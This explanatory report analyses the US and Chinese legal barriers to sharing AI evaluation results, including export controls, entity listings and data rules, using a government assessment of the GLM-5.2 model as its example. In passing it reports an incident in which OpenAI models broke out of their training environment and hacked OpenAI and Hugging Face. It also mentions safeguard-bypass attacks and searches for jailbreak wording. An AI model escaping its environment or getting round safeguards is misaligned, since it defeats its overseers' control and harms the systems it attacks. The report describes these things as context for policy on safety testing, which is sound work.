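# Legal and political barriers to exchanging AI evaluation results between the United States and China

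## What an evaluation result contains and who would exchange it

The United States and China both test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and each publishes only part of what it finds. American export rules, Chinese data and secrecy laws, lists of restricted organisations, company policies and political distrust all limit what one side can pass to the other. They restrict different things, so a rule that blocks the sharing of test questions may not affect the sharing of scores. The subject became more pressing in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the SI Dialogue, the government talks on AI that the two countries agreed in September, would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Washington's term.

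### What a test leaves behind

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, most often by breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons. Testers write tasks that stand in for parts of the harmful activity, run the model on them, grade the output and compare the grades with those of other models. In cyber tests the model usually works as an agent, meaning that software lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Testers also examine safeguards by checking whether the model refuses harmful requests and how easily a user can get around the refusal.

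CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a fairly full public example of an evaluation result. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that tests advanced models. Z.ai is a Beijing developer, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. The ExploitBench test gives a model a flawed build of Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. In biology, CAISI measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether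 the answers were right.

Now suppose a Chinese institute has tested the same model for help with cyberattacks and biology, and the two testers want to compare results. Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a natural candidate. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) included biological and chemical tests run by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) update added 17 harder scenarios to PACEbench, the laboratory's own cyber benchmark. Because the weights are public, neither tester needs the developer's permission or help. This is about the easiest case for an exchange, so any barrier that applies here will apply at least as strongly to a closed model.

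The two testers could show each other seven kinds of information. The law treats them differently, so they need separate names.

1. Scores and risk judgements. The 21.4% is a score. CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release is a judgement. Shanghai AI Laboratory states its own judgements as lines, with a yellow line for early warning and a red line for a risk it considers intolerable.

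2. Test methods. These are the conditions behind a score: the software, the prompts, the computing budget, the grading rules and the statistics. CAISI allowed the model 300 messages per ExploitBench task, for instance, and ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to users.

3. Test questions and answer keys. CAISI keeps private a set of 30 malicious cyber requests, a set of biology questions and a programming test called PortBench. If such questions circulate, they can end up in a developer's training data, and later scores then say little about ability. Methods can travel without the questions: CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, although the test itself is not public.

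4. Transcripts. A transcript is the full record of what testers asked a model and what it answered or did. In a successful cyber test it contains every command of the attack, in order. In a biology test it contains the answers themselves, including any that a safeguard should have blocked.

5. Unpatched vulnerabilities and safeguard weaknesses. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench all have patches. An agent that can exploit them might also come across a flaw that nobody has fixed, and a note of it would be useful to attackers until somebody did. On the safeguard side, CAISI has an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. The wording of an attack that works is an instance of this kind.

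6. Model access or weights. For GLM-5.2 a download is enough. Closed models are different: American developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

7. Incident notices. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists this alongside later cases at Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot. A notice would tell the other government what had happened, when, and which systems were at risk.

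Evaluation scores are hard to compare unless the testers also share their methods. GLM-5.2's results on mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also warns that its scores on one well-known programming benchmark are lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budget. Two testers could therefore report different scores for GLM-5.2 only because they set up their tests differently.

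Statistics can close part of the gap. CAISI uses item response theory, a technique from human examinations, to put results from many tests on one scale. The technique estimates the probability that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time.

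The formula fixes abilities and difficulties only relative to one another, so two testers with entirely separate private tasks get scales with no common zero. A model that both have tested can provide a common zero if they ran it in the same way and their tasks test the same skill. In the example, GLM-5.2 could do this for the cyber results without either side showing the other any questions. The biology results would be harder to compare. If the Chinese institute had graded the accuracy of the answers, its figures and CAISI's would measure different things.

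Independent testers have already reached matching conclusions about GLM-5.2. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran it on 70 cyber tasks of its own, with five attempts at each, and found it comparable to the most cyber-capable models released four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI used different tests and also placed it level with Opus 4.6.

### The American parties

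CAISI is a government office within NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers, and these agreements allow testing in classified settings. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

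CAISI can publish its own scores and methods, as it did for GLM-5.2. On its own, it could offer the Chinese government at most a non-binding arrangement, because the Case-Zablocki Act requires a US agency to consult the Secretary of State before concluding an international agreement. CAISI also cannot freely pass on what American developers tell it in confidence, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority.

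It has also become less clear who directs CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News in November, said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A Chinese counterpart would want to know whether the White House supported any understanding reached with CAISI.

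American laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are private firms or parts of them. Each can agree to share its own information, including test results, transcripts and access to its models, as far as export law and its contracts allow, but it cannot commit the government or another company. Their cooperation with Washington on testing is voluntary, and the White House had not released the framework for it as of September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Firms can also share sensitive findings by private agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and has since reported on how its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

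### The Chinese parties

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that speaks for China abroad and advises the government but does not test models itself. Its leaders' claim that the government supports it is credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

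On that description, CnAISDA can convene people and issue statements, but it has no evident way to bind its members, let alone the state. Tsinghua University, where CnAISDA has its address, reports that CnAISDA convened a workshop with more than 70 participants, including some from the American delegation to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the running example, CnAISDA could make the introduction, but a member that had run the tests would have to supply the results.

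The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, so it is in effect part of the state. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to involve companies. CAICT could describe its methods and publish summary findings, as it already does. Sharing anything more would presumably need the ministry's approval, and the companies' consent for any data they supplied.

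Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, not a government department. It publishes detailed risk reports in its own name and could offer its own scores, methods and test scenarios, subject to the Chinese rules on data and secrets that apply to any such institution. It has authority only over its own work, although its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety group of the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of Chinese institutions' evaluations are sometimes unclear, which gives an American tester another reason to ask for methods along with scores.

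Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are companies, and Z.ai has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. They have unreleased models, internal test records and first knowledge of incidents, none of which outside testers have. Like their American rivals, they can promise to share only what belongs to them. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, so the public learned more about these from CAISI's report than from Z.ai. Some Chinese AI organisations are also on US restriction lists, which changes what an American party may send them.

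### Why exchange, and what counts as one

Both sides have two practical reasons to want an exchange. The first is that comparable tests would let each side use the other's results without repeating all the work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou has called for exploring international mutual recognition of evaluation results. The second is early warning. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a proposed system through which the two governments could flag AI incidents that threaten national security.

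CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 was one-sided testing, not an exchange. The American agency downloaded a public Chinese model and examined it, as part of a remit that includes assessing the capabilities of what NIST calls "adversary AI systems". Testers in China also examine American models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Neither kind of testing requires an agreement between the two countries.

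In an exchange, one party agrees to give another something it could not have obtained alone. The United States has such arrangements with allies. In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their shared findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. China did not take part in early cooperation of this kind. When CnAISDA appeared, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that China's role in the safety institutes' joint testing was still uncertain.

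Without the other country's cooperation, a tester can evaluate only what is publicly available, and American models are generally harder to test this way than Chinese ones. Several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, so an American tester can run those models on its own machines. The strongest American models are closed, and an outside tester gets at best the public version with its safeguards on. CAISI measured the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. A Chinese institute could therefore check CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 but not the figures for the American models published beside it. Access to Chinese models can also be limited. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. Because of how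 the model was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

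## US controls on technical information and data

The main US rules on sending technical information to China are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and know-how with civilian uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The EAR have no category for AI evaluation results as such, so a sender has to assess each part of a result separately. The sender first determines whether the part counts as technology or software, and then whether it is public or comes from research intended for publication. If it is technology or software and is neither public nor from such research, the sender has to find the control category that fits it and check whether that category requires a licence for China. Scores usually do not count as technology or software, but some questions in a private biology test can require a licence.

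### What counts as technology

The EAR defines "technology" narrowly, as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. The definition is reprinted in *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's export-control agency. Both conversations and blueprints can contain such information. Under Part 734 of the regulations, information that does not meet the definition falls outside the EAR, apart from some rules on foreign boycotts (BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*).

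A score rarely falls under the controls on technical information. Knowing that GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% on ExploitBench does not help anyone write an exploit, and CAISI's judgement of where the model ranks is even less useful for that purpose. An incident notice can also fall outside the controls if it gives the time, the affected systems and the kind of harm but leaves out the technique. Most of a test method is similarly harmless, because message limits, grading rules and statistics only describe how to measure a model. Elicitation is harder to classify, because the prompts and agent software used to get a model's best performance may be what makes the attack work in a cyber test. Agent code also counts as software whatever its purpose, so it has to go through the later steps.

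Transcripts are the hardest to sort, since one file can mix trivial exchanges with a working recipe. The EAR cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, so they apply to transcripts produced in the United States even when the model is Chinese. If CAISI runs GLM-5.2 on American servers and the model writes out controlled know-how, sending that transcript to Beijing is an export, even though Z.ai could get much the same answer from its own model. Part 734 has no exclusion for information that the recipient could generate itself. US-origin items also remain subject to the EAR when they pass through an ally, so the rules would still apply if CAISI gave its private questions to UK AISI and UK AISI passed them to a Chinese institute.

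### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR stop applying to information once it is "published", which section 734.7 defines as available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference open to the interested public is enough. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 meets this test, so anyone may send it to Shanghai. The model's weights also meet it. There are a few exceptions, mainly for encryption software and files that let a machine make gun parts.

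The exclusion also applies before publication. An author may send a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if the author plans to make it public on acceptance. An American and a Chinese tester writing a paper together can therefore exchange drafts.

Section 734.8 protects fundamental research, which covers work at an earlier stage. The term means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared in the field, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that the test is whether the researchers intend to publish, even if no journal accepts the work. Research by government scientists can qualify even if their agency reviews papers before release, so CAISI's own research is eligible in principle. The exclusion does not cover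 controlled information given to researchers for use in their work. A developer's confidential description of its safeguards would therefore stay under the EAR even if CAISI later published a study that drew on it.

Research loses the fundamental research exclusion from US export controls when the researchers or their institution decide to withhold a result. This is awkward for evaluators, because a good test set has to stay secret. CAISI gives up the exclusion for its biology questions and PortBench by keeping them private, but the planned public description of PortBench can be shared in any country.

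The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) therefore restrict a confidential exchange between two safety institutes more than they restrict worldwide publication. Posting a sensitive method on the internet usually takes it outside the regulations, while a tester who instead sends it privately to a single Chinese colleague, to keep it away from criminals, may need a licence. This is close to the opposite of what a safety tester would want for dangerous information, so publishing it is a poor way to avoid the licence requirement.

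Two smaller exclusions in Part 734 may also be useful. One covers non-proprietary descriptions of systems, which could include a general account of a model or test platform. The other covers information for certain standards-related activities, which would matter if the two countries worked on test methods in an international standards body.

### Control categories, licences and deemed exports

The sender checks whatever remains against the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the reasons for control, and a country chart shows which of those reasons require a licence for each destination. Items subject to the EAR that match no entry are labelled EAR99. These can usually go to China without a licence, unless the sender knows of a prohibited use or the recipient is on a restricted list, since a listing can extend the licence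 requirement to EAR99 items. A sender who cannot tell which entry fits can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion.

Under the EAR's deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents and refugees with protected status do not count as foreign nationals under the rule. A conversation, an email or a look at a screen can release technology, according to *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, Stony Brook University's compliance guide for its researchers. Handing over the means of access can also count as a release. BIS defines "access information" to include passwords, network access codes and decryption keys, and using these to cause a release requires the same authorisation as the release itself.

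A Chinese citizen who works at an American laboratory on a visa, or is visiting as a researcher, may need a licence to read an evaluation transcript that a colleague can open freely. The reader's nationality generally does not matter if the material is public or EAR99.

### An unpublished set of biology questions

Suppose CAISI wants to share its private biology questions with the Chinese institute so that both can test GLM-5.2 on the same set. A question about what a protein does is ordinary science and contains no instructions for making anything. A troubleshooting question that describes a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus is more sensitive, and its answer key is even more sensitive because it contains the fix. CAISI would have to review each question individually and check the answer keys separately.

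The question set is unpublished, but many of the facts in it will have been published elsewhere. The EAR do not cover a fact taken directly from a journal article. For these facts, only the choice of questions is new, and that choice is hardly necessary for producing a pathogen. The rest of the set is practical laboratory knowledge that experts have never written up, which makes good test questions because a model cannot simply have memorised the answers. The EAR's exclusion for fundamental research does not exempt this knowledge, because CAISI is deliberately withholding the set.

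ECCN 1E001, the entry most likely to apply, covers technology for developing or producing a long list of materials. These include the pathogens and toxins in ECCN 1C351, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin, and the chemical weapons precursors in ECCN 1C350. Exporting technology for either group to China requires a licence. The entry covers only technology "required" for the purpose, which the EAR defines as the part peculiarly responsible for achieving the controlled characteristics. An unpublished way to raise the yield of a listed toxin would qualify, but general advice on sterile technique would not. Warfare agents themselves, such as sarin, come under the State Department's arms export rules, which are stricter and treat China as an embargoed country.

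So CAISI would probably need a licence only for the minority of questions in the set that concern listed agents and have unpublished answers. If it knew the recipient would use the material for weapons, it would need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, however harmless the content.

The transcripts of the biology test are hard to classify with confidence because CAISI did not check the answers for accuracy. A correct protocol may be controlled technology, but a wrong one is not obviously "necessary" for producing anything. Unless someone checks the answers, a cautious lawyer would treat all the detailed ones on listed agents as controlled.

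### A newly found software flaw

The rules on software flaws are more permissive, following a long dispute. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western states that coordinates export controls, agreed to control "intrusion software". The EAR define this roughly as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, either to extract or change data or to make a program run outside instructions. BIS's first proposal to adopt the control, in the Federal Register (2015), treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. BIS received almost 300 comments, many warning that the rule could cripple legitimate security research, according to its final rule in the Federal Register (2022). The United States then renegotiated the text at Wassenaar, and the revised controls took effect in March 2022.

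The resulting entry, ECCN 4E001.c, covers "technology" for the "development" of "intrusion software". A note excludes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", according to the text in Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022). Where the entry applies, the sender needs a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception is available, as the same law firm explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*.

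BIS's cybersecurity controls cover the know-how for developing exploits and, under ECCN 4D004, the tools that generate, deliver or command them. They do not cover exploit code itself or information about the discovery of a vulnerability, according to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). They also do not cover naming a product that seems to have a flaw, describing attackers' tactics or warning a network's owner of a possible break-in.

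Suppose that GLM-5.2, working as an agent in a CAISI test, finds an unknown flaw in a Chinese manufacturer's router and writes a working exploit for it. CAISI might then send any of four things: a notice of the flaw, the exploit, an explanation of how to build such exploits, or the agent software that produced the exploit. Whether it may do so depends on both the item and the recipient. The table assumes that nobody involved is on a restricted list and that the sender knows of no military or criminal use.

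| Item | Manufacturer, to fix the flaw | Non-government tester in China, for research | Chinese government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the router has a flaw | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Exploit code | Usually no licence (EAR99) | Usually no licence (EAR99) | Usually no licence (EAR99) |
| Unpublished know-how for building exploits | No licence, under the disclosure note | Licence | No licence if the body is coordinating the fix; otherwise a licence |
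| Tool for generating or controlling exploits | No licence, under an exception | Licence | Licence |

The disclosure note sets conditions on both purpose and recipient. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Incident response has a parallel definition. The manufacturer qualifies as a recipient, and BIS states that a researcher needs no authorisation to disclose an exploit and the accompanying know-how privately to a foreign vendor. A fellow evaluator such as Shanghai AI Laboratory does not qualify, because it is not responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix. A couple of commenters told BIS that the definitions were too narrow, and one of them noted that researchers also share vulnerability information when they are not fixing a particular flaw. BIS left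 the rule unchanged, reasoning that many of the activities the commenters mentioned were not controlled anyway.

The rules are less clear for Chinese government bodies. License Exception ACE, the exception for tools, allows exports for disclosure and incident response to private recipients in China but generally not to government ones. The FAQs also state without qualification that exports to such government users need a licence even for disclosure. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) points out that the note to 4E001.c removes the know-how from the control entry itself, regardless of whether the recipient is a government. That reading is consistent with the FAQs if their statement covers only items that are still controlled, such as tools. A national computer emergency response team, one of BIS's examples of a body that coordinates repairs, could then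 receive an explanation of the flaw but not the software that found it. China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities would determine what happened to the information afterwards.

BIS also defines "government" broadly, counting any entity that provides a governmental function or service and anyone acting on its behalf. CAICT, a think tank under a ministry, would very probably count. Shanghai AI Laboratory might, depending on what it does for the state. One commenter objected that exporters would have to check people's affiliations before talking to them. BIS agreed that they sometimes would and kept the rule. Its FAQs give the example of an American professional who trains a partner company's security staff in a country like China. If a few local officials and their technical advisers join the session, the training needs a licence. Organisers of a joint workshop on cyber evaluations would likewise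 have to consider whether any guests count as government.

Evaluation software could itself be a controlled tool. ECCN 4D004 covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software, and an agent framework built for exploit-writing tests arguably fits that description, even though its purpose is measurement. BIS wrote the entry with hacking platforms in mind, so an evaluator who wants to send such a framework to China would be wise to ask for a classification. Prompts that bypass a chatbot's refusals fit the cyber entries poorly because they defeat a model's training rather than a device's protections. They are more likely to be EAR99, if they count as technology at all.

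CAISI has an advantage over a private laboratory because BIS lists exports made by or on behalf of a US government agency among those that can go without a licence, under License Exception GOV. But the State Department's arms export rules, which take precedence over the EAR, may cover offensive cyber tools built for military use.

### Model weights, remote access and the November 2026 rule

The EAR briefly had a category specifically for AI models. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created ECCN 4E091, which controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. The rule that formally repealed the framework and removed ECCN 4E091 did not take effect until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced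 IC* (2026).

Closed weights therefore have no dedicated control at present and are presumably EAR99 if no other entry fits. A model specially modified to write exploits might come under the entry for tools. For most models, though, American laboratories now withhold weights from China more for commercial secrecy and security than because of the EAR's licence requirements.

Letting someone use a model is legally easier than giving them a copy. BIS has long held that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreign users, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese institute could therefore send questions to a closed American model without the model being exported. An answer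 that contains controlled know-how, however, is still itself a release of technology.

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, so Chinese companies could use advanced American chips in foreign data centres even when they could not buy those chips for use at home. The November rule requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to an entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of applications. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after it has received its chips also needs a licence.

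The threshold is high for an evaluation, at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip comes to about 15,800, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 760 of them. Running one large open-weight model takes between eight and a few dozen such chips. A joint test of GLM-5.2 on rented hardware would stay far below the threshold, even with several copies of the model running in parallel.

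A cloud provider that already rents a lot of capacity to Chinese companies could still be over the limit before the test began. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as an aggregate, which also applies across "linked" data centres that share their workloads as one system. Providers that were over the limit before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters and data-centre operators, not the testers, are responsible for this, but a nervous operator might still turn down a Chinese institute as a customer.

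A data centre inside the United States appears to be the safest place for a joint test. BIS describes the rule in its summary as aimed at "overseas" data centres but later uses the words "wherever located". However, the licence requirement applies to exporting chips or transferring them within a foreign country, and neither has happened to chips that have never left the United States. The two sides could agree on a test, run it on American servers and share the scores. The Chinese side would still need permission for any controlled material in the transcripts.

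### Help for weapons and military intelligence

The EAR mostly regulate things and information. They do not control services, and BIS explains in its cyber FAQs that hacking as such is outside its jurisdiction for this reason. Section 744.6 is an important exception. It restricts what "US persons" may do, wherever they are, to support nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants that make chemical weapons precursors, and certain military-intelligence users. US persons are American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the United States. Support includes performing a service that the person knows may assist any of these uses or users, and under the EAR knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.

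Because this restriction covers conduct, it can apply even when the information is public. An American researcher who taught a Chinese military-intelligence unit to get better results from an open-weight model could violate the restriction using only published papers. A joint safety test with a civilian institute is very different, but it could risk a violation if the institute also worked for the military, particularly if the exchange included elicitation techniques.

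BIS has already applied this reasoning to AI. In a policy statement of May 2025, it warned that US persons may need a licence to support the training of models for companies based in China if they know the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement does not separately mention evaluation results, but a developer can use detailed test feedback to improve a model, so the line between testing and helping with training is not always clear. Sharing scores with a short explanation is on the safe side of that line, while repeated advice on why a model failed at weapons-related tasks would be much harder to defend.

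### Classified and nuclear information

An item can be "not subject to the EAR" either because it is free of export control, like a published paper, or because another agency controls it exclusively. In the second case, none of the EAR's exclusions lifts the other agency's controls.

The restrictions are clearest for classified information. CAISI can test American models in classified settings, and even a numerical score from such a test may be classified because it can reveal what the government knows or fears. The responsible agency would have to declassify the score or approve its release to a foreign government, and a BIS licence could not substitute for either.

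Restricted Data is a separate category under the Atomic Energy Act. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed them from the category. The law applies whether or not a document is marked, and regardless of who wrote it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Courts have never fully tested how far the law reaches into private work. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together without access to secrets, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. Evaluators of nuclear risk face the same uncertainty when a model combines public facts into something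 more useful than its sources, which is one reason to leave such tests to people with security clearances.

The Department of Energy regulates exports of civilian nuclear technology under 10 CFR Part 810, which BIS lists among the controls outside its own jurisdiction. The rules cover technology and assistance connected with producing special nuclear material, including work on reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. China is not among the countries with general authorisation, so an American needs specific approval to share such technology with a Chinese institute. Part 810 has its own exclusions for public information and fundamental research. An American could therefore share a test that asks textbook questions about reactors, but would need approval to share one built on an engineer's unpublished knowledge of enrichment.

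### Personal data in transcripts

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025. It protects information about Americans, whatever the technical content. The rule prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give China, five other countries or people tied to them access to large amounts of sensitive personal data. "Large" depends on the type and is counted over twelve months:

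| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 US devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as names with device or account numbers | More than 100,000 US persons |

The rule applies even to anonymised and encrypted data. It sets no minimum quantity for certain data about government personnel and sensitive government locations.

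Most evaluation transcripts contain none of the personal data the rule covers, because testers write the prompts themselves and the "patients" and "victims" in them are fictional. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, as far as its report describes them. The rule matters when a transcript comes from real use. A laboratory that studies misuse by sampling customers' conversations could pass the health data threshold if a little over 10,000 Americans in the sample mentioned their illnesses. Logs from a real break-in might include the victims' files. A biology test in which a model analyses human genomes would quickly reach the rule's limit, although the rule excludes pathogen data embedded in human samples.

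Part 202 prohibits data brokerage, meaning sales, licences and similar commercial transactions. It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements only under federal security requirements, which an American laboratory would have to meet if it hired a Chinese contractor to grade real user transcripts. A free exchange between two research institutes is less clearly brokerage, but swapping one valuable dataset for another might be considered commercial. The rule exempts the official business of the US government, including work by its contractors and grantees. CAISI could therefore share transcripts that a private laboratory, acting on its own account, would first have to search for Americans' data.

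## US entity listings and other bans on dealing with Chinese AI organisations

The EAR also impose licence requirements that depend on who the recipient is, and these affect several of the best-known Chinese AI organisations. Their most important source is BIS's Entity List. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, has been on the list since January 2025, when it was still called Zhipu AI. An American tester who finds a weakness in GLM-5.2's safeguards may therefore need a licence to explain the details privately to Z.ai, the company best placed to fix it.

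### How a listing works

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to name foreign organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, as BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explain. The End-User Review Committee, chaired by the Commerce Department, decides who goes on the list. Its other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote.

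To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (BIS, *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, 2024). The committee does not have to find that the organisation broke the export rules. A listed organisation can ask for removal, and the committee then has 30 days to review the request, but the restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

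Each entry sets its own licence requirement and its own policy for reviewing applications. Many entries cover "all items subject to the EAR". Under such an entry, even EAR99 material needs a licence, according to BIS's overview page *Entity List*. The most common review policy is a presumption of denial, which means that BIS refuses applications by default.

Licence exceptions are almost entirely unavailable when the recipient is on the Entity List, and this affects CAISI as well as private laboratories. A US agency can ordinarily rely on License Exception GOV, but the Entity List rules allow an exception only if the recipient's entry provides for it, and they do not treat government senders differently.

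Even if a recipient is not on the list, BIS can notify an individual exporter that it needs a licence for that recipient.

### What can go out and what can come back

The Entity List applies only to items subject to the EAR, and only when they go to the listed organisation. BIS has jurisdiction over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, according to its *Can I purchase items from a company that is listed*. Receiving something from abroad is none of these. For example, after BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, Americans could import Huawei phones and pay Huawei for them, but they needed a licence to send a phone back for repair, according to BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020).

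If Z.ai sent CAISI its internal test transcripts of GLM-5.2, US export law would not stop CAISI from accepting and reading them. Once the files were in the United States, however, any unpublished technology in them would be subject to the EAR, and CAISI would need a licence to return that part to Z.ai with its comments. An exchange with a listed organisation can therefore easily become one-way, and a Chinese developer has little reason to hand over transcripts if it gets only scores in return.

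Anything outside the EAR, such as scores and published material, can still go to a listed organisation without a licence. CAISI's staff could discuss their report on GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's engineers if they kept to what the report contains. BIS does not forbid such contact, but it regards any transaction with a listed organisation as a "red flag" that calls for caution.

The restrictions matter once the exchange becomes technical. If CAISI's unpublished agent code is EAR99, for example, CAISI can send it to an unlisted Chinese institute without a licence but needs one to send it to Z.ai. The wording of an attack on GLM-5.2's safeguards is harder to classify. It might count as technology because Z.ai would use it to repair the model, so a cautious lawyer would want BIS's opinion before anyone sent it. CAISI could avoid the question by publishing the attack, but then every user of GLM-5.2 would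 have it before Z.ai could respond.

BIS warns that releasing technology or source code to a foreign national who works for a listed organisation may need a licence as a deemed export, even at a meeting in the United States.

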